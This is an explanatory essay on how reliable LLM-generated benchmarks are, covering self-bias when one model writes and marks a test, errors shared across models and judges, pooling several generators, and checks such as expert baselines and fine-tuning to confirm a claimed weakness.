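If one model writes a test and also marks it, all four sources of self-bias can operate at once. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, examined this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 short texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three then translated the texts into English, and the model that had written a text marked the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers turned the marks into rankings. These are the average ranks, where lower is better:

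| Translator | Test by Gemini | Test by GPT-4.1 | Test by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model scored highest on the test it wrote, so the choice of translator would have depended on which model's test was used. Claude won its own test by the widest margin but came last on the other two.

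To separate writing from marking, Xu and colleagues also had an independent scoring program mark the translations of model-written texts, and had the models mark translations of texts that people had written. The next table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test, or with its own marking, than with the other two models in that role:

| Model | Writing only | Marking only | Writing and marking |
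|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because writing and marking together produced more bias than writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, marking human-written texts produced more bias than writing and marking together. This comparison is rough because the texts differ, but only Claude's figures clearly suggest that one bias adds to the other.

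These figures compare a model's rankings with those of its two rivals, not with human rankings, and the rivals favour themselves too. A model that ranks itself one place higher ranks each rival half a place lower on average. About a third of each figure could therefore come from the rivals' bias, though the exact share depends on how many translations tie.

### Why would writing a text help a model translate it?

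Models do better on tests they wrote partly because they can avoid writing text that is hard for them to translate. In one version of the experiment, the generator had to write a reference translation along with each text, and its texts were easier to translate than when it wrote only the text. The difference was largest for Gemini in Bemba, where the average error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. But the self-bias remained when the generator wrote only the text, so this can't be the whole explanation.

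Xu and colleagues attribute most of the rest to repetitive writing. They had asked for a range of topics, lengths and styles, but a model that knows little Aymara reuses the same few words and phrases. Its texts resemble one another more than they resemble the other models' texts, even when the topics differ. In one of the worst cases, an Aymara text by Gemini about mobile phones repeats the word *lurawinak* dozens of times. When Gemini translated the text, it replaced the repetition with a sensible phrase about "carrying out various other activities". About 22% of Gemini's texts had such repetition, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

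Broken texts can explain only a little of the bias, however. The percentages that Xu and colleagues report imply that Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its 89 broken texts, GPT-4.1 from eight and Claude from five. A difference of four to seven texts out of 400 can't move an average rank very far. Claude wrote no broken texts at all, yet it had the largest bias when it both wrote and marked. The milder kind of repetition may still matter, and the researchers tested this with a filter. From each model's 200 texts, they picked the 50 least like its others and compared them with the 50 most alike. With the independent program marking, the bias on the varied texts was lower:

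| Model | 50 most alike | 50 most varied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.21 | −0.05 |

The paper describes the effect as weakest for Claude, but by these figures it was strongest. The filter needs only about four times as many texts as the test will use, but it doesn't correct bias in the marking. When the generators also marked the translations, choosing varied texts instead of random ones reduced Claude's bias only from 0.62 to 0.60 and didn't reduce GPT-4.1's at all.

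### Self-bias is worst where new tests are most needed

The differences between languages fit this explanation. Gemini showed no self-bias in Kurdish, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Kurdish having more text to learn from than the other three languages. GPT-4.1 and Claude still favoured themselves in Kurdish, by 0.15 and 0.43 places. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the bias nearly disappeared. No figure was larger than 0.15 places, and in four of the six cases the model ranked itself slightly lower than its rivals did.

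A second task, in which the models wrote questions for a chatbot and marked the replies, gave a similar result for two of the three models. Gemini's bias was close to zero in English and 0.39 in Bemba, and Claude's rose from about zero to 0.18. GPT-4.1's bias was about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba, so writing the questions in a well-documented language doesn't always remove the bias.

A test can also show little bias because it is too easy. On translations from Chinese to English, Gemini gave itself an average of 6.000 out of 6 and gave each of the other models 5.998. The test may be fair, but these scores are too close to show which model translates best.

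Self-bias therefore seems to be largest in the languages with the least text, which also have the fewest human-made tests for comparison. A researcher who filled that gap using one model as both writer and judge would get a test whose scores depend heavily on the model's own habits. Newer models may write better Bemba than the three from 2025, but they will still write some other languages badly.

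The same could happen with neglected jobs. A model that knows little about a job will put more mistakes into its answer keys, and wrong keys were the largest source of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Writing items from documents offers some protection. GPT-4o failed most of the ORQA items it had written that way, so it had no overwhelming advantage on them. We can't tell from the published scores whether it had a small one, because there is no human-made version of the test to compare.

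Even in Bemba, generated tests are useful for comparing models that had no part in making them. Xu and colleagues used tests written by the three large models to compare three much weaker open models. All three tests ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third, by wide margins. The main difference was that Qwen scored lower on GPT-4.1's test than on the other two. A Zambian organisation choosing between open models could reasonably rely on such a result, but it would have much less reason to trust a test written by Claude that ranked Claude above Gemini.

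### Pooling several generators

An obvious remedy is to have several models write the test, so that none of them takes a test that is entirely its own. Yuan and colleagues' method, Silencer, does this in four steps:

1. Each generator lists the topics and other features on which the questions should vary, then uses the other generators' lists to improve its own.
2. The generators write their questions, and another generator, picked at random, rewords each one.
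3. Every generator answers every question. The original writer reads the answers, with the reasoning behind them, and decides on the key again.
4. A program combines the tests into one. It takes more items from a generator if the scores on that generator's test agree closely with the scores on the combined test. Changing the mix changes the combined scores, so the program repeats the calculation until the mix settles.

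Averaged over three subjects and two ways of writing items, Silencer cut self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on a human-made one rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method uses about 30% more text than ordinary generation, which is a modest price. The results for mathematics show how much the different steps contribute:

| Version of the mathematics test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-made test |
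|---|---|---|
| Separate generators | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| With the tests pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| With the pooling weighted as in step 4 | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Pooling accounts for about three quarters of the drop in self-bias, mainly by diluting each model's advantage on its own items. If seven models contribute equally, each has written only a seventh of the items, and the other models' advantages on the rest offset its own. Self-bias under equal pooling was therefore lower with seven generators (0.008) than with three (0.031).

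Dilution doesn't correct any answer keys, though. Only step 3 does, and it had little effect. By o3-mini's assessment, the share of correct answer keys in mathematics rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one in nine was still wrong even though the test had almost no self-bias.

### Mistakes that the generators share

A test can have no self-bias and still be full of wrong keys, because self-bias depends on how models differ. Yuan and colleagues give a proof that makes this clear. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y to a question, and suppose there are T models. If each model takes the test with its own key instead of a key from one of the T models picked at random, average accuracy rises by

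(1 ÷ 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and models gain on average from writing their own answer keys. It is zero when all the models give the same answers with the same probabilities, whether or not those answers are right.

If a country changes its rules on overtime pay and every generator was trained only on the old ones, each will write items with the old figure in the answer key, and the others will confirm it. A model trained on the new rules would then lose marks for correct answers, while the models with outdated information would pass. The test would wrongly show a weakness in the first model and miss the real weakness in the others. Comparing the generators with each other wouldn't reveal the error, because they would all give the same outdated answer.

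*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

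Kim and colleagues also replaced the answer key with a single model's answers. Models weaker than the one that supplied the key scored too high because they shared some of its mistakes, while stronger models scored too low because some of their correct answers were marked wrong. A test therefore can't show that another model knows more than the generator if the generator wrote the answer key from memory.

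Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. For two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions, it is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3, or 52%. If they agree on 76% of the questions, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the probability a model gives each option, not just its final choice. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their ability.

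Some of this agreement may come from faults in the benchmarks. If an answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will both be marked wrong and will seem to share a mistake. Better models would give the right answer to such questions more often, which would produce the same trend. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested chose the same answer to one question and were marked wrong. The scores alone can't show whether the models or the key was wrong.

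Similarity between models also affects marking. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions and Llama scored 51%. The effect wasn't limited to models from the same family, so using a judge from another company may not remove it. Zheng and colleagues, however, found only modest family effects in BenchBench.

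The best recent models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases where the right choice was known. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, any two of them would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases. The actual rate was 7.7 times as high, or about 5%, so when one was wrong, another was usually wrong too. The paper sums this up as an effective number of judges,

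n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, that comes to 1.4.

Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the effective number of judges rose to 3.8. But the panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of these cases, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

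*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in this neglected field with 305 multiple-choice questions written by law students and lawyers. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (That is an overestimate if it includes questions that only one model missed, since those would count as full agreement.) The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. If the majority answers had been used as the key, about 48 of the 305 would have been wrong, and Gemini would have lost marks on some questions it had answered correctly. Some of the hardest questions were unfair, such as those about a document that the models couldn't see, but these were too few to explain most of the 48.

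Keeping only the questions on which all the models agree would help, but less than it would if the models made their errors independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and on those they matched the majority view 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed. People disagreed among themselves on many of the items, so some of the models' errors are debatable. Even so, unanimous agreement between models is not enough to establish an answer key. Keeping only the questions with unanimous answers would also remove every question that only some of the models can answer, and those are the questions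 that distinguish between them.

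## How to check whether a generated test shows a real weakness

No single check can show that a failure comes from a real weakness rather than a wrong answer key, an unanswerable question, a question about a useless fact, the test format, a weakness in a different ability, or chance. The table lists six checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
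|---|---|---|
| Giving the model the source along with the same items | Most wrong keys; a format the model can't follow | Whether the question makes sense without the source; whether anyone needs the fact |
| Expert review | Wrong keys, unclear questions, useless facts | Format, chance, and faults that the experts overlook |
| Expert baseline | Unanswerable questions; facts that people in the job don't know | Chance; format problems that affect only models |
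| Items from a second generator | One generator's quirks and mistakes; chance, if there are enough new items | Mistakes that generators share |
| Human-written items | Mistakes that generators share | Human mistakes; chance, if there are few items |
| Training on the gap, then an independent test | Items that teach nothing useful outside the generated test | The cause of the failures, if training doesn't help |

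### Checking the items that the model failed

If a model fails a question but answers it correctly when given the source passage, it lacked the information. The answer key probably follows from the passage, and the question's format didn't cause the failure.

This check can't detect a question that makes sense only next to its source. Human writers produce such questions too. A well-known reading test includes "What day was the game played on?", which is impossible to answer without the accompanying paragraph about Super Bowl 50. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had a model reword questions like this one to name the game before using them without the paragraph. A model that generates questions from a document can easily make the same mistake, so a person should read each question before seeing the passage.

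Expert review checks for more kinds of fault. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA (about negation) and DROP (about quantities), using the same guidelines as the originals. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared the generated and human-written items. They judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid and 58% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%. They often preferred the generated items, which followed the guidelines more closely.

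The generated DROP questions were also much easier, with all five models tested scoring 17 to 24 points higher on them than on the human-written ones. So reviewers can tell whether an item follows the rules, but their approval is little evidence of how hard the test is. This matters less for a claimed weakness than for a claimed strength, because a test that is too easy makes models look more capable than they are.

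Reviewers also need to check items that weren't used to refine the instructions. Gill and colleagues revised their instructions to GPT-4 Turbo until all 16 DROP questions in a small sample were valid. In a larger sample of about 100, only 88.7% were valid.

For an expert baseline, people who can do the task take the test. CondaQA asks the same question about four versions of a passage, and people got all four right 81.6% of the time. Llama 3.3 scored 48.5%. Unanswerable questions can't explain a gap that large. If people had done as badly as the model, the result would have shown little about the model.

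*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, took unusual care over its baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the topics and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two attempted each task, with the same time, computing budget and coding agent as the models, and the best attempt became the baseline. That standard is sensible for claiming that a model beats experts, but too strict for claiming that a model is weak. The experts' average would be fairer for the second claim, because if two experts each have a 50% chance of solving a task, at least one of them will solve it 75% of the time, and a model as good as either of them would look 25 percentage points worse than "the experts".

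*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took the test, how they were recruited and qualified, how long they had, and how their test differed from the model's. In a test of occupational knowledge, the most important difference would be whether the people could look things up.

All three checks reuse the items the model failed, so they can't show whether a pipeline happened to pick the few things the model gets wrong. The next step is to get new items.

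### Items from a second generator

If a model fails one generator's payroll questions and passes another's, the first generator is under suspicion. The choice of generator matters, since Xu and colleagues found that it can change which translation model comes first. *BenchBench* (March 2026), by Zheng and colleagues, makes this comparison on a large scale:

1. A program summarises a human-made test in a "domain card", which lists its topics and typical terms. There are four such tests, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about what other people believe. Versions in Chinese and versions with pictures bring the total to nine.
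2. Six models each write about 300 items from every card, with quotas for topic, format and difficulty. About a quarter of the items are meant to be tricky. (One of the nine versions has eight generators.)
3. Ten or twelve models answer the items. A program marks most of the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the 22% or so that a program can't.
4. Automatic checks remove items that break the rules, are ambiguous or seem to have a wrong key. Of 16,669 items, 14,893 remain.

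The result is a table for each version, with a row for every test-taker and a column for every generator. The table helps locate the cause of a low score. A test-taker that scores low in every column is probably weak in the subject. If every test-taker scores low in one column, that generator's test is either hard or faulty. A single low score in an otherwise ordinary row and column suggests something specific to that pair of models.

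These are the results for the six generators over all nine versions:

| Generator | Items removed | Average discrimination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Generators that wrote more invalid items also tended to write items that discriminated less, with a correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their items are faulty. This is plausible, since a wrong answer key penalises models that know the answer, but the correlation is based on only the six generators in the table. With six pairs of unrelated numbers, a correlation at least that strong would occur about one time in five, and this one weakens to −0.15 when GPT-5 mini is excluded.

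The weak link between answering questions and writing them (a rank correlation of 0.37) also seems to be based on six models. A random order would produce a correlation at least this high about a quarter of the time, so the data are compatible with no link or a fairly strong one.

The differences between subjects are more useful for choosing a generator. Qwen3-Next came last overall, but it wrote the most discriminating items of the six generators in the Chinese computer science version, at 0.434. A generator's record in one field is therefore a poor guide to its performance in another, which is a problem for anyone who tests a pipeline on a familiar subject before using it on a neglected task.

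The effects of model family were modest. In the English computer science version, which had the widest range of companies, most families scored up to 2.6 points higher on items written by their own family, but Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own. These differences in raw accuracy aren't adjusted for how hard each test was. Claude's items were about 3 points harder than the others for the whole panel, which accounts for roughly a third of its deficit. The automatic checks may also have removed much of the bias, because they target wrong answer keys, which were the largest source of self-bias in the experiment behind Silencer.

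Those checks removed about 4% of the items labelled easiest and 20% of those labelled hardest. Harder items are more difficult to write correctly, but also more difficult for a model to check, so some of the discarded items were probably sound. The remaining items were easy, and in English computer science the test-takers averaged between 85% and 91% on every generator's items.

Two people also checked 146 of the items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five. Their reported agreement rate implies that they agreed on only one of the five, so a single reviewer could miss many of the serious flaws.

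The generators all worked from the same domain cards, so anything missing from a card is missing from all six tests. A more independent check would give each generator different documents. Each card summarises an existing human-made test, so BenchBench can't be applied directly to a task without one.

### The trouble with agreement

Most developers of generated tests defend them by showing that their results agree with human judgments. *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) does this for a method that needs only two prompts. A model uses the first to write a question. This prompt has blanks for the topic, difficulty, style, length and the background of the imagined user, which allow nearly ten million combinations. A judge uses the second prompt to score the answer from 1 to 6. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote 500 questions in each of four languages and judged the answers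 of up to 22 models.

They compared the results with the rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. This table shows how often each test put a pair of models in the same order as the voters did:

| Test | English | Chinese | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated questions | 85.7% | 83.5% | 84.8% | 84.6% |
| Standard benchmarks, averaging the scores | 82.7% | 82.7% | 75.8% | 79.5% |
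| Standard benchmarks, averaging the ranks | 88.7% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Real questions from Chatbot Arena, translated where needed | 90.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 92.3% |

The generated test beats the usual way of combining standard benchmarks in all four languages. Averaging the benchmarks' ranks instead beats the generated test in English and Chinese, and trails it in Korean by two pairs out of 78. The result is still impressive given that the English questions cost about $5 to write. In translation, the method got 79% of pairs right, compared with 81 to 83% for specialised scoring programs applied to professionally made tests.

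Agreement with voters' rankings isn't a sensitive test of the items. When Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, wrote the questions and Llama 3.3 70B judged the answers, 78% of the pairs of models still came out in the voters' order, compared with 82% when Claude wrote the questions and the judge stayed the same. The models tested differed widely in ability, so almost any sensible question would help to rank them. The questions also had no answer keys that could be wrong, because the judge scored each answer directly. Agreement rose by only 2.5 points between 100 and 500 questions, which suggests that 100 is enough for an overall ranking. But 100 questions spread over fifty jobs would give each job only two, which is too few to find a weakness in any one of them.

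Close agreement with existing rankings also means that a test has revealed little new about how models rank. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* reports a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings for a set of 500 prompts that a pipeline picked from real conversations. The set is therefore a cheap way to reproduce a ranking that people had already produced. The same result would be a failure by AutoBencher's measure of novelty. If a new test disagrees with the old ones, it may have revealed a weakness that they miss, or its items may be bad, and the rankings alone can't show which.

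This dilemma applies only to the order of the models, since a test can have no novelty and still reveal a weakness they share. Nor does agreement on the order validate the scores. The five models in Gill and colleagues' study came out in the same order on both versions of DROP, even though the generated version was some 20 points easier. Majurski and Matuszek had a similar result when they pooled questions from several generators and compared them with human questions on the same passages. The correlation was 0.91 for models' ranks and 0.74 for their accuracy. (A model had reworded most of the human questions and written wrong options for them, which may have made the two sets more alike.)

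Generating a new version of a trusted test is one way to make disagreement between tests informative. Both versions should measure the same thing, so if they rank models differently, the generated version hasn't revealed a new weakness. GPT-4o came last of five models on the human-written CondaQA questions but first on the generated ones. The scores were close and the human-written set apparently had only 116 questions, so luck may explain part of the difference, but the generated version clearly isn't a safe substitute.

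Neglected tasks usually have no trusted test to reproduce, but researchers can still check part of the process by planting a weakness. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a benchmark's items into a tree of skills and looks for branches where a model does badly. To test the program, the researchers invented results for an imaginary model that was worse at certain skills, then measured how well the program recovered those skills. This method can show that a search for weaknesses works when the items are sound, but not whether the items are sound.

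### What a small expert-written sample adds

Experts can't write a full test for every neglected job, but a small sample is enough to check a large claimed weakness. Suppose a model gets 60% of occupational questions right in general, and a generated test suggests that it gets only 25% right for one occupation. People in that occupation write 20 questions. A model with no special weakness there would get seven or fewer right only 2% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 25% would do so 90% of the time. Seven or fewer is strong evidence for the claim, and a higher score is fairly strong evidence against it. The same sample is nearly useless for small weaknesses, because a model with a true rate of 50% would get seven or fewer right only 13% of the time.

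This calculation assumes that the experts' questions are about as hard as the generated ones. They may well be harder, as Gill and colleagues' were. To allow for that, people in an occupation where the model did well could also write 20 questions. The writers shouldn't see the generated items, because they may imitate them, or the model's answers, because they might then keep only the questions it fails.

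Some organisations already have suitable questions in their records. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used questions that people had put to two internal assistants at Pega, a software company. (A RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, system looks up passages in a collection of documents and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.) An expert removed irrelevant questions from one set and corrected the assistant's answers. Each set had just under 100 questions. The researchers then had GPT-4o write 100 questions from each assistant's collection of documents, and did the same for two public datasets.

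The generated questions were useful for comparing systems that differed only in how they looked up passages, since the rankings were similar to those from the human questions. They were not useful for comparing systems with different language models, because the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed. Each comparison involved only four or five systems, so the exact correlations mean little. But without the human questions, nobody at Pega would have had reason to trust one comparison more than the other.

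The human questions were also vaguer than the generated ones, and answering them often took several passages, whereas a single passage was usually enough for a generated question. All the systems did worse on the human questions. The marking can also be biased. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that generated tests of search engines often overrate systems built on language models, especially when a model also judges which results are relevant. A small human sample can help here too. ARES, an earlier tool that van Elburg and colleagues describe, uses 150 human-labelled examples per field to correct its judges.

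### Human-made tests have faults too

Holding generated tests to a standard that human-made ones don't meet would be unfair. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited two human-made benchmarks for scientific agents. Their tool, BenchGuard, gives a model all the parts of a task together (the instructions, the reference solution, the marking program and the software setup) and prompts it to look for contradictions.

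ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis tasks, which its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed several times. The audit found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. Two of these defects cause a model that follows the instructions to fail. In one task, the instructions name one data file, but the reference solution uses another. In another, the instructions ask for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that spells out a molecule's structure, but the marking program checks for names such as "Foscarnet".

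For the second benchmark, BIXBench, other experts had already rechecked 50 bioinformatics tasks and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 separate problems. Five models together found 20 of them for under $15, while the best single model found 13. All five also found that one reference solution leaves out two samples, which the instructions don't mention and the experts had missed. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know a solution well stop noticing the choices built into it. But the models produced 383 findings in all, many of them duplicates or minor points, so a person still has to sort through them.

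These defect rates look worse than the roughly 5% that workers found in AutoBencher's items, but an agent task has many more parts that can go wrong than a short question. Gill and colleagues' study provides a fairer comparison, because the same reviewers judged machine-written and human-written items by the same guidelines. They found the two about equally valid. So machine authorship alone isn't enough reason to dismiss an apparent weakness, and apparent weaknesses found with human-written tests need many of the same checks.

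### Training on the gap

A developer can also train the model on some of the items it fails and see what changes. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, worked out the logic with small models that had done well on a standard test and badly on a harder variant. They trained each model on a few examples of the variant and distinguished three outcomes:

- The model catches up on the variant and keeps its old score. It had probably just not seen enough examples of that kind.
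- Neither score changes. The variant has probably exposed something that this type of model can't easily learn.
- The old score falls. The two tests probably conflict in some way, perhaps because one of them contains a pattern that the other lacks.

One variant added the words "and true is true" to a sentence without changing its meaning. Training one of the models on a hundred such examples closed over 90% of the gap, but training barely helped with spelling mistakes.

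A third variant tested reasoning about numbers, and training on 100 examples closed the whole gap for the same model. Three simple rules were enough to get over 80% of the items right. For example, 35% of the items contained "more than" or "less than", and the answer to nearly all of those was "neutral". The model probably learned this pattern, since 100 examples seem too few to teach it arithmetic. Its score on the original test also fell.

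A higher score on more items from the same generator is therefore not enough to show a real weakness. Suppose a developer trains a model on generated payroll questions, then tests it on new generated questions and on questions written by payroll clerks. If only the score on generated questions rises, the model has learned patterns specific to the generator's questions. If both scores rise, and by more than they do after the same amount of training on something else, the model probably lacked knowledge that payroll work requires. The clerks' questions should also use a different format, because otherwise the training may only have taught the model how to present its answers. If neither score rises, the developer learns little, since the training data may have been poor or the weakness hard to fix.

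Zeng and colleagues did part of this check by generating training data for the mathematical skills that EvalTree had identified as weak. Accuracy rose 2.5 times as much as it did with general mathematics data, which is good evidence that EvalTree had found skills worth training. But the final test used other items from the same benchmark, so it doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to mathematics problems from other sources.

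### Do language models know nothing about actuaries' work?

ORQA has four questions for actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Qwen 2.5 7B each answered them three times, and all 48 answers were wrong. Krishnan and colleagues call this a blind spot, but four questions are too few to rule out chance.

If the models had guessed at random, the chance of all 48 answers being wrong would have been about 1 in 6,000, so they must have favored particular wrong options. The models may share a misconception, but if they all chose the same option, the first thing to check is whether the answer key is correct.

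The easiest check is to ask GPT-5.4 the four questions again and include the quoted sentences from the source. If it then gets them right, it lacked the information, as it did for many other ORQA items that it could answer only with web search. If it still gets one wrong, an actuary should read that item first.

The actuary should also review all four, checking whether each rule is current and whether someone in the job would know it. Actuaries specialise, so a rule about pensions may be unfamiliar to one who prices car insurance. A few other actuaries could then try to answer the questions without looking anything up. If they get only one in four right, the models' failure shows very little about their fitness for the work.

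If the items pass the earlier checks, a second generator should write at least 20 more from different documents. If GPT-5.4 gets seven or fewer of those right, the original result is unlikely to be just bad luck with four questions, but the two generators could still be making the same mistakes.

Human-written questions are easier to find for actuarial work than for most occupations, because actuaries' professional bodies publish practice questions for their exams. Many of these test probability and finance, and the models have probably seen them in training. A good score would count against the broad claim that models can't do actuarial work, but it wouldn't show that they know the rules in ORQA's documents. Twenty questions from actuaries' recent work would test the claim better. Training a model to close the gap would be worth the expense only if it failed those questions too.

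Until someone runs these checks, the published scores support a much smaller claim, which is that four models consistently miss the same four questions.
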